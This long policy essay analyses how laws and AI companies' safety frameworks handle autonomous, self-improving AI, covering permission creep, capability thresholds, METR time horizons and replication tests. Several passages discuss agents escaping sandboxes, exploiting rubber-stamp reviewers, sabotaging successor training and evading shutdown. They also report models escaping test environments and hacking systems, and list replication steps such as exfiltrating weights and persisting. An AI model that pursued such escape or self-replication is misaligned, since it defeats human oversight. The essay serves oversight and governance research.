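A camera that stops an industrial press when a worker's hand comes too close is a device that detects people. The regulation puts ordinary devices of this kind in Part B of its first annex, where an outside assessment isn't always compulsory. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that a third party must assess these. A camera whose behaviour evolves in this way moves from Part B to Part A, even though it does the same job. Self-evolving software that only chooses the colour of the press's display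 wouldn't fall under Part A, because it has no safety function.

The regulation also restricts self-evolving machines designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Safety software must record data on its decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. A machine may not change its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard. Before selling the machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as its behaviour evolves in the intended way.

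This model makes sense for a narrow machine, whose task and movement space are fairly easy to define. It is harder to apply to an agent whose task is "keep the company's software working". The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that a manufacturer trained once and then froze. If it doesn't, a manufacturer might avoid Part A by training the camera at head office and sending out the improvements as updates.

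The Omnibus requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Permissions can widen step by step

A customer might buy version B and approve every repair in January. In March the customer lets it correct spelling mistakes without asking, and in June lets it make any change that passes the automated tests. By September it can also update the live servers at night. The customer now has something very similar to version C without ever having decided to switch.

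Something like this already happens with Claude Code, since experienced users approve its actions automatically more often than new users do. Certificates would help if they had to be renewed each time the permissions widened. However, Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor updates, and each of the customer's changes might look minor compared with the previous version. The certifier should compare each update with the last fully reviewed version.

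Supervision can also weaken while the permissions stay the same, as with the reviewer who spends ten seconds on each repair. Suppose the model is much worse than before, and four of the 400 daily repairs are harmful. If the reviewer catches only a tenth of the harmful repairs, an average of 3.6 a day still get through, so B is almost as dangerous as an unsupervised system.

Feng and colleagues recognise the problem. They conclude that a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to a level 4 agent that needs one simple approval first. They leave open how to prevent rubber-stamping, and how to stop a misaligned agent from exploiting it to gain more autonomy. One partial remedy would be to mix known bad repairs in with the real ones and count how many of the bad ones the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer rejected too few, the company would have to treat B as unsupervised.

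Permissions can add up across customers too. If each of 10,000 companies lets C repair its servers, each decision might be reasonable. But all the copies share a model, and a bad update could damage thousands of companies on the same night. No customer granted that combined reach or can see it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a similar danger, in which an agent that controls almost every consumer device causes a catastrophic loss of data, but they regard such concentration of power as the bigger problem. Only the developer or a regulator can add up the permissions, so some duties should depend on the total.

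### An agent may exceed its permissions

Permissions limit an agent only if something enforces them. A sandbox is software, and version C is good at finding faults in software. An agent that found a fault in its sandbox might gain access that nobody meant to give it. An assessor therefore can't judge whether a permission will hold without knowing something about the agent's abilities, because a sandbox that safely contains a weak model may not contain a stronger one.

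The developer also loses control of permissions once other people have the model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a developer can't monitor or update a downloaded copy, or withdraw access to it. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for under $200. A criminal with a copy can choose the scaffold, the tools and the permissions.

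Toh and Jain propose tiers of access that depend on capability, autonomy, the field of use, and the system's declared purpose and safety record. A system goes into the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands". A developer couldn't get a very capable agent into the lowest tier by selling it as a teaching aid. The rule keeps the main advantage of regulating by setting, since a dangerous job can still raise the requirements for a fairly weak model.

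Narayanan and Kapoor would object to strict limits on releasing models. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that such limits burden toolmakers and honest users because of what criminals do. They also say freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so governments should concentrate on protecting likely targets, for example by helping hospitals and schools find their own security faults. That would be worth doing under any trigger, and it would also help against an agent that escapes its sandbox, because the systems outside would be better protected. But they admit that attackers aren't held back by how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Delaying a model's release by a few months could therefore be useful if hospitals used the time to repair their software.

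### Use inside the developer's own company

Rules about settings usually start with those where a system can harm the public. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, for example, doesn't include AI research. If the developer runs version D only on its own computers, D may never assess a job applicant or handle a hospital's records. But its most serious effects might come later, through the successor it helps to train.

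A supporter of this view can reply that a developer's own research is also a setting. The machinery regulation already treats a company that builds a machine for its own use as a manufacturer, so a factory can't avoid the rules by never selling its home-made press. A law could similarly list AI development as a high-risk use. Strict duties might begin when an AI system is allowed to do any of the following without approval:

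- start a large training run;
- change the tests that its successor has to pass;
- copy a model's weights;
- put a new model into use.

This is a good reply because the developer already has to control access to its computers, so its records should show which systems have these permissions. An inspector could check those records without first deciding whether D is generally intelligent. The rule would also cover the five connected services that together do D's work, if it applied to the whole chain of approvals.

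Exceptions could weaken this approach. The machinery regulation excludes machines specially designed for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories. That may be reasonable for a prototype press, which can injure only the people near it. An AI company could ask for a similar exception, and D would probably qualify as research.

Once the rule covers internal use, it closely resembles the trigger that pairs autonomy with self-improvement. The main difference is that strict duties begin only when the company grants permission, so it avoids them while people still supervise the research. But if the safeguards take six months to build, the company has to start building them before it grants permission, and it needs tests of the system's abilities to know what the safeguards must withstand.

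### How the view sorts the four versions

On Feng and colleagues' scale, version A is at level 1 if the user directs the work and asks for suggestions. B is closer to level 4 if it chooses and prepares the repairs and a person only approves them. B would be lower if that person also helped plan the work. C and D are both at level 5 if users can only watch them and switch them off. The levels separate B from C fairly well, but they don't separate C from D, even though those two differ in what they can change.

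Considering the setting as well can reverse the order. C on the hobbyist's website might need only a backup and an off switch. A could need trained staff and careful testing if it suggested repairs to the hospital's prescription software, because a person might copy a bad suggestion without understanding it. B would need at least as much care there, including checks on whether its reviewers were catching mistakes. At the hospital, C would need narrow access and a reliable way to undo its repairs, or the hospital might decide not to use it.

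D would have the strictest duties if the law counted AI development as a high-risk setting. Otherwise, D could have fewer duties than A does in the hospital.

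## How AI companies word the trigger, and whether it would act in time

The EU's list of high-risk uses leaves out AI research, so a developer that ran version D on its own computers would be bound mainly by a policy it had written itself. Such a policy names certain levels of ability in advance and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve. The protection they give depends on their wording, especially on how long a dangerous change could go on before the company had to respond.

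### The levels in force in December 2026

The table paraphrases the levels that deal with autonomy or AI research and development (R&D) at three companies.

| Company and level | What counts | What the company looks at | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of AI | No fixed test; for the pace, a comparison with two baselines | Plans for stronger security, full logs of AI development, alignment assessments, tougher attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports |
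| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Heavily used systems with access to sensitive assets could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | The systems' abilities and tendencies, and how well people monitor them | An account of the risk in its regular reports |
| OpenAI: High self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Tests on research and engineering tasks | Security controls |
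| OpenAI: Critical self-improvement | AI R&D is fully automated | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google DeepMind: R&D acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Early-warning tests and a broader assessment | High security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
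| Google DeepMind: R&D automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same | Higher security, and the same review |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026 and still has a set of R&D levels. The table uses their September 2025 wording.

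Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met its automated R&D threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind report on one model at a time. OpenAI found that GPT-5 (August 2025) fell short of the High threshold for self-improvement, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) had reached neither R&D level, but both companies have since released much stronger models.

Most of these levels concern ability or speed, and a company could reach several of them while people still approved every step. Only Anthropic's level for high-stakes settings also covers permission and reach, because it combines a moderate ability to act alone and evade detection with heavy use and wide access. Anthropic expects it to apply first inside AI companies, where a system could tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety, a situation that closely matches version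 D.

Another Anthropic rule depends almost entirely on permission. Anthropic's risk reports, which come out every three to six months, must cover any internal model it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". D would qualify if the company ran it on a large enough scale, whether or not it sped anything up. The rule only requires Anthropic to analyse and report the risk, but it applies early and is easy to check.

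### From copying itself to doing AI research

The first policies focused more on autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains resources and runs copies of itself without human help. In Anthropic's 2023 policy, this ability triggered stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included autonomy among its four domains (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024). A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to keep extra copies of itself running on rented hardware. OpenAI's 2023 framework also tracked "model autonomy".

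All three have since moved away from this. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would not automatically trigger safeguards. It said it had chosen the threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and no longer thought replication at that level called for the stronger safeguards. At the same time it added a threshold for AI R&D, because AI could advance too quickly and unpredictably for the company to keep up with evaluating new risks. It also thought that automating AI research might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

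OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that self-improvement became a "tracked" category, while replication moved to the "research" categories, which cover risks OpenAI understands less well or can't yet test properly. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) lists evading safeguards and preventing shutdown among the other research categories. Google DeepMind's current framework has no separate autonomy domain, and its newest version merges misalignment with machine-learning R&D.

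If replication at a certain level does little harm, a company can reasonably stop treating it as a trigger. The lack of a good test is a weaker reason to do so, because the risk might be just as large even though the company can't enforce a threshold yet.

The change also moved attention from whether a model could escape to whether it could speed up research. But a model that copied itself onto rented servers might be dangerous without making research any faster. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems while pursuing a task. Escaping a testing environment falls far short of sustaining copies of itself for months, but these incidents make the older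 threshold look harder to do without than it did in 2024.

Speed also matters because models can be stolen. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for models that reach its R&D levels. A thief might be able to use such a model to build better ones without any safeguards.

Anthropic's R&D threshold has changed a lot. In March 2025 the company split it into a lower level, at which AI could fully automate entry-level research, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower level, but said that confidently ruling out that level was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, only a remark that adding earlier or easier ones might be sensible.

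At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to explain the risks from misaligned models and what it had done about them. Its regular risk reports now do this whether or not anyone can prove that a model is below the threshold, so removing the threshold did not end the explanations, though it may look as if Anthropic removed it just before crossing it. When a duty takes little effort, performing it regularly is better than arguing about whether a model has reached a threshold.

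### What counts as twice the pace

Anthropic has had to clarify its remaining R&D threshold twice in 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve. The two can be quite different, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still wait just as long for their experiments to finish.

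Anthropic's example shows how demanding the rule is. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The two multiply, for a ninefold gain. Because gains compound, two normal years of progress give

9 × 9 = 81

so the company has doubled its pace if it makes an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain is twice as large as normal, but the pace is only log 18 ÷ log 9, or about 1.3 times the usual one.

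For the doubling to count, the new pace must exceed both what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would bring even more acceleration if it continued.

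The July revision addressed a harder case, in which human researchers are running out of easy ideas. Without AI, progress would have slowed to half its former pace, but AI help doubles it, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the slowdown might keep offsetting the help from AI and the trend might continue. It says the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

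That decision makes sense for a threshold about runaway growth, but it leaves a gap in a threshold for autonomy, because human supervision can disappear without any acceleration. In this case, AI systems could be doing a large share of the research, with people understanding less of it every month, and the threshold would stay unmet because the total pace of research looked normal.

### Why a threshold based on observed speed acts late

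If research runs at a constant multiple of its old pace,

former progress = pace × time

Anyone who waits to see whether a faster pace lasts is letting progress accumulate at that pace.

| Pace | Three months of waiting | Six months | A year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as fast | 6 months of former progress | 1 year | 2 years |
| Three times | 9 months | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| Five times | 15 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |

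OpenAI's Critical level has this problem in its second test, which requires a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it used to take, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time, and the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation. At that pace, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before the test was met if "several months" means three months, or six if it means six months.

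The delay is longer than the waiting period alone, because a benchmark score published today reflects research from months ago. If faster research takes four months to show up in a finished model, and the company needs another six to be sure the trend is real, it learns of a doubling in pace ten months after it began. By then, research has advanced as far as it would have in 20 months at the old pace. The company may then have to build the safeguards. If that takes six months and research continues at the new pace, research advances by the equivalent of another year at the old pace.

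These calculations assume that AI progress continues at a steady pace. If each generation of models speeds up work on the next, much more progress would happen in the last months of waiting than in the first. But the danger from what used to be a year's progress depends on the starting model. If that model is weak, the result might be only somewhat less weak. A company would also probably notice something odd well before its formal test was positive, and it would be free to act then.

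Full replacement of the research staff is also a late sign, because AI could speed up research before then. If AI did four-fifths of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research could run up to five times faster, and the company would still need its researchers. A shortage of computing power for experiments would probably keep the gain smaller.

A better rule would let a company act on forecasts. Anthropic's rule does, because its wording, "observe or expect," covers a doubling that has not happened yet. However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to examine than an acceleration that has already happened, because the company must first show how it made them.

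### How Anthropic's threshold was met

Anthropic's case in the autumn of 2026 is the first real test of any of this. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article, compares three versions of the filing:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
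- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress and not on what it had seen from current models.

The 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, concludes with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the statement about where the company's research is heading, because the system card's conclusion is about a single model.

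Anthropic may still have been late. In August it had reported an acceleration of less than twofold, but METR, which saw the private version of that report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, the gain would then be 76-fold rather than 81-fold, a difference nobody could measure reliably. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. At twice the former pace, the 118 days from then to 10 November would bring progress that used to take nearly eight months. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations, however, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

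METR's wider study estimates that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That range runs from well below Anthropic's threshold to far above it, so even a careful outsider with unusual access couldn't say within a few months when a doubling began.

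Other outsiders have much less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. A safety-minded company should keep details of how to speed up AI research private, but the public then has to take Anthropic's word for a threshold that now depends on Anthropic's expectations.

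### What happened once it was met

Reaching the threshold required Anthropic to do very little. It describes the safeguards for this threshold as plans, and the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals that it will grade itself on, "not hard commitments". It plans to do ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical AI development, and have AI systems search those logs for threats from insiders, including other AI systems. Its policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as making a strong argument that even a state-backed team couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

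One safeguard was ready in time. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards on 6 October, nearly three months ahead of schedule. The goal was to do at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme for finding such flaws. The system covers only the filters against chemical and biological weapons advice, but its early completion shows the benefit of starting before the threshold, much as Karnofsky recommends with his buffer.

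One of Anthropic's firm commitments may not apply yet. An outside reviewer must examine a heavily redacted risk report if it covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated R&D threshold. Anthropic has met the threshold because of its overall progress, but says that Mythos 5.2 has not. On a literal reading, the company has crossed the threshold without having a model that triggers the review. This may make no practical difference, because Anthropic had already invited METR to review its August report. It is still awkward that the threshold now describes a whole research operation, which fits Drexler's account of how AI improves, while one of the main duties still depends on individual models.

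OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, requires a halt, which would stop the progress in the table above from accumulating further, but one of its two tests could take months to show that the level has been reached. Anthropic's threshold can be met early, on a forecast, but then requires little that the company wasn't already planning. Neither company has written a rule that combines Anthropic's timing with OpenAI's duty to halt, presumably because a forecast alone could then stop its research.

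### Criticism of OpenAI's Critical level, and alternatives

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a 2026 post, makes several complaints about the Critical level. OpenAI doesn't explain what would make a research agent "superhuman", although AI already outperforms people at many narrow tasks. It hasn't defined the safeguards that would let development resume. It also decides for itself whether a model has reached the level, despite having a large commercial interest in the answer. The system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none for self-improvement.

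The post proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and that OpenAI commit in advance to a more concrete one. The first proposal seems right, and the experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally thought that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold. But in the METR review, independent experts with good access still couldn't settle the question, so outside judgment has limits. The second proposal would make the threshold harder to interpret loosely, but concrete tests go out of date sooner, which is why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024.

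The complaint about undefined safeguards dates back to at least 2025, when *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. This might be a problem even if the halt were certain to happen. The company would have time to think, but if it were under pressure to restart, it would be choosing the standard it then had to meet.

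OpenAI has been more cautious about its Critical level for cyber capabilities than about the one for self-improvement. In 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. "Can't rule out" is a much better standard for avoiding delay than "has been sustained for several months", because it treats uncertainty as a reason for precautions. Anthropic would probably have met this standard for self-improvement by July.

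Google DeepMind (2025) says that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added lower, "tracked" levels for some risks. The independent review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but finds the new section on governance thin, and criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute's broader AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Since the institute collected its evidence, all three companies have to some extent changed their policies, or at least the practices around them.

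The research group Forethought has proposed a threshold at three times the former pace of progress, along with earlier warning signs. Without the warning signs, this threshold would be reached later than Anthropic's twofold one. If a company then waited six months to confirm it, 1.5 years' worth of progress at the former pace would have taken place. The warning signs are therefore the more important part of the proposal, and it would make sense to attach the first duties to them.

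Clymer, Duan, Cundy and colleagues (2025) start earlier still in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. They recommend four measures for the point when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development:

- Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does much of that work.
- They should be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
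- They should quickly tell their government about any potentially catastrophic risks that the automation creates or reveals.
- If rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic abilities becomes possible, they should have security that prevents anyone, including an AI system, from stealing their most important software.

"Significantly" is vague, but that does less harm here than in OpenAI's policy. The second and third measures take little effort, so a company that adopts them a year too early wastes little. Anthropic's planned logs would meet most of the second measure's requirements. The first measure does the most to preserve human supervision, but it could be much more burdensome. If D runs ten thousand experiments a week, its developer can understand the important ones only by slowing D down or by trusting another AI system to choose and explain them.

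### The companies' case for not acting too early

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case that its models are safe. Anthropic needs good evidence about what competitors are doing to keep either promise, and it admits it will often lack that evidence.

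The companies also worry about wasted effort. Anthropic found in 2024 that testing its models every three months took time its teams could have spent improving their methods, so it changed the interval to six months. It has also found that a detailed list of controls fixed in advance is too rigid for future models. Google DeepMind says it wants to balance reducing risks against access and innovation.

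The argument about competition gives a company a reason to avoid a long pause that its rivals don't join. It is a much weaker reason to delay keeping logs, improving security or keeping a government informed, since none of these would give a rival the lead. Like the cost calculations for a hard takeoff, the argument bears more on how demanding a duty should be than on when the first duties should start.

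Competition also gives each company a motive to believe it is the careful one. Every leading developer could sincerely accept Anthropic's argument, and then none would pause. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it calls for outside bodies to govern all frontier developers.

### Slowing down without being required to

On 30 November, 20 days after the disclosure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays that the policy didn't require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. But he also thinks companies need to slow down enough to manage the present stage.

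Anthropic has postponed pretraining (the main training run) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before training the next generation. Amodei presents the delay as proactive rather than a response to any incident, and the quoted passage doesn't mention the R&D threshold. Anthropic may delay the run further if it isn't satisfied by January.

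It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Johnson reports that it separately limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The limit on internal use is the kind of precaution a rule about internal permissions would require.

The most relevant measure for self-improvement is a waiting period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit, and would like the law to require a longer wait.

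Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these measures achieve.

| Measure | Estimated median effect |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous abilities arrive 2–3 days later (probably a slight underestimate) |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout a takeoff | Full automation of AI R&D arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |

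Six weeks of delay gains only two or three days, probably because research continues in the meantime. When the run finally starts, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November, which makes up most of the lost time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a delay may hurt a company a lot commercially and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. The main benefit should be better security and alignment when training begins, which the estimate in days doesn't measure.

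Unlike any of the thresholds, the waiting period has a larger effect as self-improvement speeds up, and nobody has to measure the acceleration or agree on when it began. If each round of improvement, from one model to the next, takes 120 days, adding 14 days slows the process by about a tenth. If the rounds shrink to 28 days, as in OpenAI's example, the same 14 days slow it by a third. A company running D would only need to record when it finished training each successor and when it first used that model for research.

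However, someone has to decide which models advance the frontier. A developer could make many small updates, none of which seemed to count, and never wait. Fourteen days is also a short time to find out whether a model is hiding something. Lifland thinks the wait would be worth having but should be longer, and prefers a pause in AI R&D while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

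A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether the six-week delay is a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be planning to spend those weeks refining them anyway. Readers can't tell from the announcement, but evaluators from METR and two other organisations might be able to, because Anthropic has given them access similar to an employee's. They could check whether the run was due in November and whether the 14-day wait takes place, although Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and is free to end it.

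## Whether autonomy and self-improvement can be measured

Unlike Anthropic's 14-day wait, most of the companies' thresholds require someone to measure what a model can do. Counting the operations in a training run is easier, but the count is only a rough sign of ability. The best-known direct measure of a model's ability to act autonomously is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

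### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each of them self-contained and with a result that a program can check. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the successful times to get each task's length. (For some tasks it relies on estimates.) It then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. Reviewers look at suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length:

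log-odds of success = *b* × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds of success are even.

Suppose *b* is 0.6, an invented figure. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success to about 55% of what they were. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and 1.39 ÷ 0.6 is 2.3 doublings, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^2.3, or about five. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the curve gives:

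| Success rate required | Longest task |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The right row for a rule depends on the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A hospital that lets version C repair its software unattended needs the bottom row, or a much stricter standard. An agent trying to copy itself onto a rented server may have to succeed only once, so even the top row could be too demanding. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Time horizons are therefore better evidence about whether a model could do something dangerous than about whether it will avoid mistakes.

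A ten-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A developer who knows which of these groups a task belongs to can predict whether the agent will succeed much better than from the horizon alone.

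### How precise the latest values are

| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 5 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | |
| Best public models, February to March 2026 | About 12 hours (5 to 61) | About 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes) |
| Companies' best internal models, same period | Probably 16 hours or more | Probably 3 to 4 hours |

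The figures for the two Claude models come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The others are from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises it. METR published an updated plot on 20 November. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Task length here presumably means the 50% horizon.

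The ranges in brackets matter more for a trigger than the central estimates. The range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. If a duty began at 40 hours, it could have started with that model or a year later. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite contains few very long tasks, and the human times for those are more often guesses. Of the 228 tasks in the version released in January, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those (METR, 2026). Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable.

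The 80% horizon is less uncertain. Its range, from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, covers about six months of progress, presumably because METR has plenty of tasks of the length at which the curve reaches 80%. A regulator who had to choose one of these numbers would make fewer arbitrary decisions with the 80% horizon.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the curve fitted to the data. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about five weeks of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore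 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So doubling a threshold set in hours doesn't always require the same increase in ability.

The November update adds tasks that take people far longer and some open-ended ones, which should make estimates of very long horizons less speculative. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the update, describes these abilities as increasingly hard to measure. This suggests that METR doesn't think its tests have kept pace with them.

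### Tests of autonomous replication

A long time horizon in software doesn't show that a model can survive by itself on rented computers, which also takes money, an account and some way of avoiding shutdown. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published an early measurement of these abilities in April 2025. Its RepliBench has 20 families of tasks in four groups:

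- **Obtaining resources**, such as money and computing power, which can involve passing a provider's identity checks.
- **Getting the weights out**, by copying a model's files past security controls.
- **Replicating onto other computers**, by setting up a working copy there.
- **Persisting**, by keeping the copies running for a long time.

The institute tested five models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when limited to the hardest variants. The models could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights past simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a robust set of copies running. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but were improving quickly.

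If a model is allowed ten independent attempts at a task, it needs only a 7% chance of success on each to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Allowing ten attempts is sensible when an agent can fail unnoticed and try again, but too generous when the first failure would alert someone, as a clumsy attempt to copy the weights might.

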